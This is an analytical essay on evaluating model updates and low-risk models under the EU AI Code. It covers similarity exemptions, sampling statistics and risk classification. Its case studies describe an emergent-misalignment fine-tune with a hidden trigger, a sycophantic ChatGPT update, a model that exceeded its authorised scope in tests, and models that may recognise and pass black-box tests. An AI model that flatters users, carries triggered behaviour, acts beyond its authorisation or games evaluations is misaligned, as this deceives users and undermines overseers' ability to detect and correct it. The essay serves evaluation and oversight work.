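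Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will replace it with a more capable one within a month, or if it passes the Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

### The Code's test for a similar model

The test in Appendix 2 compares a new model with a safe reference model separately for each systemic risk. A new chatbot might be similar to last year's version in its chemical weapons risk but not in its cyberattack risk.

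A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. A later model qualifies if it has completed the full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models. It can use someone else's model only if it has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

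The company then considers how the new model could cause harm. The update counts as minor only if the company does not reasonably foresee any risks of harm that are materially different from those of the reference model. For example, it would not count as minor if the reference model could only discuss chemicals and the new model can order them.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk. However, the company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The benchmarks can be "light-weight" but must be at least state of the art.

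Suppose both versions of the chatbot score 80% on 200 chemistry questions. If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference between the scores has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the new version could really be 8 points better. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,100 questions, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, so equal scores on a short test shouldn't be enough.

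The remaining condition covers changes that benchmarks miss. The company must not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities (what the model is inclined to do) or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. A chatbot with the same benchmark scores but a weaker filter could fail this condition. A model whose reasoning is harder to read could also fail it if the company relies on monitoring that reasoning.

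If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or to do the work it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the company to withdraw the new model in the meantime.

### Updates that need no outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 exempts a model that passes this test from independent external evaluation of the risk in question. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release for that risk, and it may not have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

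Charnock and colleagues propose AL1 mostly for releases for which the Code may require no outside testing. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot for a few days. If the change doesn't undermine the reasons for releasing the old version, Measure 7.6 doesn't require a new assessment. If the change does undermine those reasons, but the new version is similar enough to a safe reference model, the company must assess it but doesn't need an external evaluator. If the new version isn't similar enough, the company generally does need one, and the evaluation must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which AL1 often can't support.

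A company that uses the exemption must justify the comparison in its Model Report and explain why no external evaluator took part. The AI Office can question the claim and ask for more samples of the test results, but the company ran those tests itself, and the public may see nothing. Companies are likely to consider the exemption routinely, since the template framework that METR (2025) released for them to copy has a separate section on similarly safe models.

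A voluntary outside check of the exemption would be a good use of AL1. The evaluator could rerun the benchmarks on both versions, compare refusals and look for new tools in the list of permissions. The evaluator would need access to the old version, which AL1's list doesn't mention, though Charnock and colleagues argue elsewhere in their paper for continued access to models that newer versions have replaced, so that others can repeat an evaluation.

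### Where the similarity test is weak

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. This loophole is smaller than it seems, because it mainly helps companies that had strong models in 2025 and are releasing others of about the same strength. When the Code came out, its chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. METR put o3's time horizon at an hour and a half, compared with about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol a year later. A leading model of 2026 would score far above any of the old models, so it couldn't be exempted by using one of them as a reference. A company only now catching up with o3 can't use o3 as a reference either, because it doesn't have OpenAI's weights.

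Saturated benchmarks are a bigger problem. If the reference model already solves nearly every task, a much stronger model will get nearly the same score. METR said in May 2026 that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Two models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours might both solve almost everything in it, so equal scores wouldn't show that they were equally capable. A company could hardly call such a benchmark state of the art for this purpose, but harder benchmarks with long tasks are rarely light-weight.

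Even a test that is far from saturated can be too noisy to show a difference. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a margin of error so wide that a successor with a horizon a hundred times longer would still fall inside it.

Small gains can also add up. Ten successive gains of 2% make a total of 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). If each version could serve as the reference for the next, a company might reach that total without any step looking significant. Appendix 2.1 prevents this only if a version that used the exemption has not "completed the full systemic risk assessment". The better reading is that it hasn't, because Appendix 2.2 describes what an exempt model skipped as parts of the full process that the company may later have to complete. On this reading, an exempt version can't become the next reference, so the company must compare the tenth update with the same reference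 model as the first. A company could argue instead that an exempt version has completed the full assessment, because the exemption is part of the process.

A fixed reference also makes the drift easier to measure. If the original scores 50% on a benchmark, a 2% relative gain raises the score to 51%, and an evaluator would need about 39,000 questions per version to detect the change reliably. After ten such gains, the score is about 61%, and about 320 questions per version are enough. The AI Office could close the remaining gap by stating that exempt versions can't serve as references.

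The condition about known differences has a different weakness, since a company can meet it more easily by looking less hard for them. The Code limits this by requiring benchmarks and a search for new risks, but neither is likely to reveal an unexpected change in what a model is inclined to do, which somebody has to look for by comparing the two versions' behaviour.

### Comparing two versions by sampling

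An outsider who suspects a particular change can count how often each version does something. The number of trials needed per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the old and new versions. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). To detect a failure rate that doubles from 1% to 2%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 trials of each version.

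| Rate in old version | Rate in new version | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

For short answers, 2,300 trials are easily feasible at AL1. A chemist who spends a minute on each of the 4,600 answers would finish in about ten working days. The same comparison is usually infeasible for agents that work for hours on each task.

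The evaluator must also decide in advance which behaviours to compare. Someone who compares 100 behaviours at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold that corrects for all 100 comparisons raises the number of trials needed from 2,300 to about 5,500 per version.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a method that doesn't require the evaluator to choose a behaviour. They wanted to know whether companies that host open-weight models really serve the model they advertise. The tester sends the same prompts to two versions, collects several answers to each and scores how similar the answers are. The test then compares three averages:

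difference = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new

If the two versions are the same, answers from different versions should be about as similar as answers from the same version, so the difference between these two similarities should be close to zero. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recalculate the difference each time, and compare the original with these values.

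Gao and colleagues' method had a median statistical power of 77.4% against changes such as compression, watermarking and fine-tuning when given an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

Comparing a model's answers before and after an announced update is of limited use, because the company has already said that the model is different and the test doesn't show whether the new version is worse. The test is more useful for checking that customers get the version evaluators tested. METR received two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within four days, and models can keep changing after an evaluation ends. An evaluator could keep a set of answers and compare them with the released product's, but would need to control for differences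 in the system prompt and filters, which also change the answers.

Token probabilities make the comparison much cheaper, but using them requires AL2 access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request only one token of output and track the average probabilities the model assigns. They report that this can detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

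### A fine-tune with side effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) shows that training compute can badly understate how much an update changes a model's behavior. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised dictators, gave harmful advice and declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

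An AL1 evaluator who asked open-ended questions would almost certainly have noticed the new behaviour, because at a rate of 6%, 50 answers have a 95% chance of including a bad one. But an evaluator who used only the 200 chemical-weapons questions might have missed it, because it appeared in conversations about boredom, marriage and philosophy.

The information that comes with AL1 would have helped very little. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with users requesting it for a security class, and that model did not become broadly misaligned. At AL1, a developer lists the domains its fine-tuning covered, and it could truthfully describe both datasets as "programming".

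They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Without the trigger, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so even 1,000 ordinary questions would probably have produced at most one misaligned answer.

These researchers deliberately chose bad training data, and a company that checks its data may never see so large an effect. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect without code in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Even harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests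 it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. An evaluator with AL1 access could detect that increase with fewer than 100 questions per version.

Deeper access may give an earlier warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified an internal feature in misaligned models that is associated with toxic characters. In some experiments, this feature became more active before behavioural tests showed any misalignment. The paper also found that a few hundred good examples could largely repair a model, so a company that catches the problem can fix it with little extra training.

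### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

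OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

The update was therefore small in every respect except its effect on GPT-4o's behaviour. An AL1 evaluator could have detected the change by showing both versions the same bad business plans and counting how often each approved them. If approval had risen from 10% to 20%, about 200 plans per version would have been enough to detect the difference. But an AL1 evaluation for dangerous capabilities, the kind Charnock and colleagues had in mind, would probably have passed the update, because it didn't make the model better at chemistry or hacking.

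The EU Code might not have helped either, even if it had been in force. Its four specified systemic risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unintended flattery doesn't fit any of them well. Signatories must also consider other risks, and the European Commission's text gives public mental health as an example, but each company decides for itself whether flattery poses such a risk.

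OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update supports the argument that lighter testing is acceptable when a company can notice and reverse its mistakes. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was so obvious, but a milder increase might have lasted for months.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra's version number suggests a minor update. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

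An AL1 evaluator could probably have found this fault. UK AISI found the same kind of fault in GPT-6 Astra with a supply-chain test, without access to the model's internals. If GPT-6.1 Astra had completed out-of-scope attacks at its predecessor's rate of 29.2%, ten runs of the same test would have had about a 97% chance of showing at least one.

It would have been harder to show that the update was worse than its predecessor. If the rate had risen from 29% to 40%, an evaluator would have needed about 290 runs of each version to detect the increase reliably.

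If OpenAI's internal results had shown a material increase in risk over the reference model for loss of control or cyberattacks, the company would have had difficulty treating GPT-6.1 Astra as similarly safe. If it had run only capability benchmarks, it might not have known about such an increase. An outside evaluator who found and reported one would have had the same effect as the internal tests, because the company would then have known about it and could no longer have claimed the exemption.

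## When a model counts as low systemic risk

Charnock and colleagues also suggest AL1 for a new model that poses low systemic risk, but they don't define "low". The phrase could mean that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk don't cover the model, or that the rules cover it but it isn't very dangerous. A company that confuses the two may test a dangerous model lightly because no law requires more.

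### What the law counts as systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to the copy of the law in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, the risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of the harm they do or could foreseeably do. Sayssa (2025) explains in *Systemic risk* that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition is therefore relative to the most advanced models and sets no fixed level of danger.

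Comparing capabilities is difficult, so the law uses training compute as a stand-in. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the rule that a model presumably has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

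A company whose model is above the systemic-risk threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities don't justify the label, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also apply the label to a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

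The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. On the day the European Commission published the final text, they warned in a separate statement that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute within a few years. They asked the Commission to fix this by raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, giving companies a quick way to contest the label, or announcing that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

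The threshold hasn't changed. In late November 2026, the European Commission's online text of Article 51, which included that year's amendments to the Act, still set it at 10^25. The Commission's guidelines on which general-purpose models the Act covers date from 18 July 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists no newer version among the Commission's guidance up to July 2026.

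### Low risk inside the category

The EU Code requires outside testing only for models in the systemic-risk category. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the Code's minimum and suggest it for low-risk models, so they must mean models in that category that pose little risk. This sounds contradictory because the category is for models that rival the most advanced ones.

Most low-risk models that carry the systemic-risk label do so because of the compute threshold. A model can pass 10^25 operations in training and still be far behind the leading models, and if the chairs were right, there will soon be hundreds like it. But a company that can show its model is far behind has a better option than AL1 testing. It can contest the label and, if it succeeds, avoid the obligations altogether.

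A model near the frontier can also pose little risk of one kind and a lot of another. For example, a model with excellent programming skills but little knowledge of biology might be low-risk for biological weapons and high-risk for cyberattacks. Signatories have to assess each of the Code's four specified risks separately. "Low systemic risk" should therefore refer to a specific risk, and an evaluator may need only AL1 for one risk but fine-tuning access for another.

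The Code doesn't define "low" either. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory sets tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the limit when a release is due.

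Signatories also have to leave a safety margin. It should allow for tests that didn't get the best out of the model, for improvements after the assessment, and for safeguards that fail. A cautious version of the rule would be

measured score + measurement error + gain from better elicitation + later improvement < tier

Suppose a chatbot becomes dangerous when it can answer 70% of the questions on a hard chemistry test. (All figures here are invented.) It scores 35%, and the evaluators add 8 points for measurement error, 15 for better elicitation and 10 for later improvement. The total is 68%, so the chatbot just qualifies as low risk. A score of 45% would not qualify, even though it is far below 70%, because the same allowances would bring the total to 78%.

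The allowance for elicitation is the hardest to set. The Code suggests looking at how accurate similar past assessments were, so a company could check how much its older models' scores rose after release as people found better ways to use them.

Under the Code, a model's risk also includes the risk from all its versions, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards, so a company can't call a model low-risk just because customers get a version with good filters.

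### Three difficult models

A small general model, such as the one with 8 billion parameters that falls outside the category, is the easiest case. If researchers have fine-tuned and attacked much stronger models without getting useful help with biological weapons, this one is unlikely to provide any. AL1 testing should be enough to confirm that it is as weak as its size suggests, though it may be more capable if its maker trained it on a stronger model's answers.

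A specialised biology model is much harder to classify. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^24 operations to train a model on DNA sequences so that it can design new ones. That is a tenth of the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. It is ten times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, but the model must also be able to produce text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model that performs only a narrow range of tasks isn't general-purpose even if it meets both conditions, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

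The law on systemic risk therefore doesn't cover the DNA model, however dangerous it is. The Commission can't designate the model either, because its power extends only to general-purpose models. AL1 wouldn't help much. The model writes no chain of thought and never refuses, so two of AL1's five items are useless, and the evaluator can't tell a harmless sequence from a dangerous one by reading it. The list of excluded training data would be useful, since it might show that the laboratory left out viruses that infect people. But someone with the weights could add that data back by fine-tuning, and an AL1 evaluator can't test how well that would work.

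The third model is a chatbot of modest ability with 200 million users. It can't design a weapon or hack a company, and AL1 may well be enough to confirm that. Manipulation is different because the harm grows with the number of users. If each user has one conversation and one in 100,000 of these is seriously manipulative, the chatbot will manipulate 2,000 people. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1,000 people would be manipulated, an evaluator would need to check about 600,000 conversations and find no serious manipulation in any of them.

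It isn't clear that the law would count a modest chatbot with a very large audience as a systemic risk. The Code treats reach as adding to a systemic risk but requires a link to high-impact capabilities, which such a chatbot lacks. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk because of either its impact or its capabilities, so a very large audience might be enough.

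| Model | Inside the legal category? | Biological weapons | Manipulation | Is AL1 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | No | Probably low | Depends on its audience | Usually |
| DNA model | No, and the Commission can't designate it | Possibly high | Low | No |
| Modest chatbot with 200 million users | Only if the Commission designates it | Low | Uncertain | For weapons, but not for manipulation |

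Being outside the category is therefore poor evidence of low risk.

### The circularity objection

Charnock and colleagues expect a company to choose an access level based on how much risk its model poses. But outside evaluators need access to assess that risk. If they start with AL1 because the company believes the risk is low, and AL1 can't reveal the danger, their clean result will seem to confirm that AL1 was the right choice.

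The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues show how this could happen. Some of the models regained their knowledge of hazardous biology only when they were fine-tuned, so an AL1 evaluator would have called them low-risk.

Using a model's risk level to decide how much access outsiders need isn't fully circular, because the company already has full access to its own model and can fine-tune it before deciding. The objection is about whether outsiders can trust the company's decision, since an outsider with AL1 access can't check the decision that limited them to AL1.

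The best support for classifying a model as low systemic risk is what the Code calls model-independent information, meaning evidence gathered without testing the model. Suggested sources include research literature, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and studies of other models on the market. If experts agree that making a certain weapon takes years of laboratory practice that no text can replace, that limits the risk from any chatbot. Such evidence is less useful for judging what a particular model is inclined to do, so it works better for assessing weapons risks than loss of control.

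This evidence matters because passing a weak test isn't enough to reclassify a risky model as low-risk. Suppose a shallow test flags 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (invented figures). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous, given its test result.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
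| 5% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

A clean test result roughly halves the risk in every row. The risk in the last row is low mainly because it was low before the test, so a company that wants to justify AL1 should show outsiders its evidence for the 0.1% estimate.

Open-weight models provide another way to show that a new model poses low systemic risk, because anyone can download them and test them as deeply as they like. If researchers have fine-tuned a stronger open model, studied its internals and still got no useful help with nerve agents, a weaker new model probably won't help either. The evaluator can rely on the deep testing already done on the open model and needs AL1 only to check that the new one is weaker. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same level of elicitation, because a new model tested with poor prompts will look weaker than an open one that experts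 have spent months improving.

A common variant of this argument is that a new model adds little risk if attackers can already download a better one. A thief would gain nothing by stealing a model that is less capable than one with public weights, so the Code exempts signatories from its security rules for such models. But if the open model can help someone make a nerve agent, a slightly weaker chatbot probably can too, and it may reach people who would never have installed the open one. The comparison then shows that the release adds little risk, which is a reason not to blame it, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

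A company can also start with shallow tests and go deeper when something prompts it to. The Code has signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that may depend on time, compute, user access or new tools, and extend the assessment if the results warrant it. In the example, 40% of the dangerous models would still pass the shallow test, so some triggers should not depend on test results. A company might promise evaluators deeper access whenever it gives a model new tools, lets customers fine-tune it or learns of an incident with a similar model. A large safety margin also helps, since a model far below the danger level will stay below it even if the shallow test missed a lot.

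### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

An inability argument tries to show that a model can't do a certain kind of harm even when somebody pushes it to. It is a type of safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for things like nuclear plants, and researchers have published templates for AI. For the chatbot and chemical weapons, the argument might go like this:

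1. Experts have identified the realistic ways in which the chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon.
2. In each of these, the attacker needs the chatbot's help with at least one difficult task.
3. The evaluators' tests are no harder than those tasks, so a model that fails the tests would fail the tasks too.
4. The chatbot fails the tests even when evaluators push it as hard as a capable attacker would.
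5. It falls short by enough to allow for mistakes and later improvements.

If all five are true, the chatbot can't make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one.

Outsiders can check much of this argument without access to the model. A chemist can judge whether the list of scenarios is complete and whether the tests are easier than the real work. Only step 4 depends on elicitation, and AL1 matters most there. A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, but this argument needs an upper bound, so the evaluators have to persuade readers that nobody else could have elicited much better performance from the model.

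This is why helpful-only access is so important. If the customer version refuses every question, evaluators learn nothing about step 4, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to answer. With a helpful-only version, they can at least see the model attempt the questions. Under the Code, a signatory's report should also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited".

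Evaluators should check that the reduced-refusal version refuses almost nothing and does as well as the customer version on harmless chemistry. If it does worse, the process that removed its refusals may have damaged it, and its failures on the dangerous questions are weak evidence of low risk. Evaluators can also report how much scores rose with more work. If the first week of better prompts and tools added 12 points, the second added 3 and the third added none, they may be near the limit of what these can add.

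Evaluators still won't know what fine-tuning would add. Charnock and colleagues write that black-box access gives evaluators a better understanding of potential upper bounds, but that fine-tuning on custom data gives "a more reliable upper-bound". An inability argument at AL1 therefore needs a reason to think fine-tuning wouldn't help much. For example, the model might be small and wasn't trained on the relevant chemistry, or researchers might have already fine-tuned a stronger model without success.

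Arguments that a model is low risk because it lacks a dangerous capability work better for weapons and hacking than for manipulation. Making a nerve agent involves steps that most people can't do, so evaluators can test whether a model can help with those steps. Almost any chatbot can flatter someone or tell a lie, so evaluators have no comparable task to show that a model can't manipulate people.

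### When black-box tests can rule out a risk

The EU Code's best support for using AL1 is the exception in its first recital, which accepts less than the state of the art where that is enough for systemic risk to be "conclusively ruled out".

It is more sensible to read "conclusively" as "beyond reasonable doubt" than as "with certainty". No black-box test can provide certainty, but neither can a white-box test of a leading model, so the exception would never apply if certainty were required. The recital also concerns only systemic risk, not every possible failure. Evaluators can therefore rule out systemic risk even if a chatbot may occasionally give a dangerous-sounding answer that is no use to anyone.

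On this reading, AL1 can sometimes meet the standard for a capability. The helpful-only version of the model should be far below the danger level, researchers should have tested a stronger model in depth, and customers shouldn't be able to fine-tune the new model unless the evidence also covers fine-tuning. The black-box tests then complete a case that was already strong, but they wouldn't be enough on their own.

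Black-box tests can't meet the standard for loss of control when a model is strong enough to recognise a test and to do damage if it misbehaves. Even if its answers show no problems, a reasonable doubt remains, and deeper access may not remove it. A separate recital on the precautionary principle supports this conclusion, since it stresses caution where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

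The company judges this first. It must record why it chose its method and show that record to the AI Office on request, but the AI Office may disagree. CSET wrote in July 2025 that following the Code would bring a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act. However, in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) explains that only official harmonised standards can do that. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any that cover general-purpose models.

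### How long a low rating lasts

A model can become more dangerous even as the law comes to treat it as less risky. OpenAI's o3 was among the most advanced models when the Code came out in July 2025, but a year later GPT-5.6 Sol was far more capable. By the AI Act's relative standard, o3's capabilities no longer looked high-impact. Yet o3 could still do everything it could do in 2025, and people had had a year to find better ways of using it.

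Better tools can make an unchanged model much more capable, as METR's comparison of two scaffolds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggested. If a company knows roughly how fast tools are improving, it can estimate how long its safety margin will last:

time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ current level)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and its current limit is two hours. If better tools double that limit every six months, the agent will reach eight hours in a year, so a low rating is valid for a year at most. The company should reassess the agent well before then.

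Comparisons with open-weight models also go out of date, but they tend to become more favourable to the company. If the best open models trail the frontier by six months, for example, they will overtake a leading model released today in about six months. Its availability will then add less risk than it does now. The total risk to the public may still have risen, because anyone with enough computing power will have access to the capability.

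The Code's six-monthly updates cover only a company's most capable models on the market, so an outdated rating for a weaker model may go unnoticed. The company has to reopen a weaker model's assessment only when something undermines its original justification, such as people using the model with new tools, and someone has to notice the change first.

Companies can make this less likely by putting an expiry date on the rating. They already have to estimate when their future models will reach a higher risk tier, and they could make the same estimate for an old model used with better tools. An expiry date is much less useful for a model whose weights the company has published, because the company can't withdraw the model if a later assessment goes badly.
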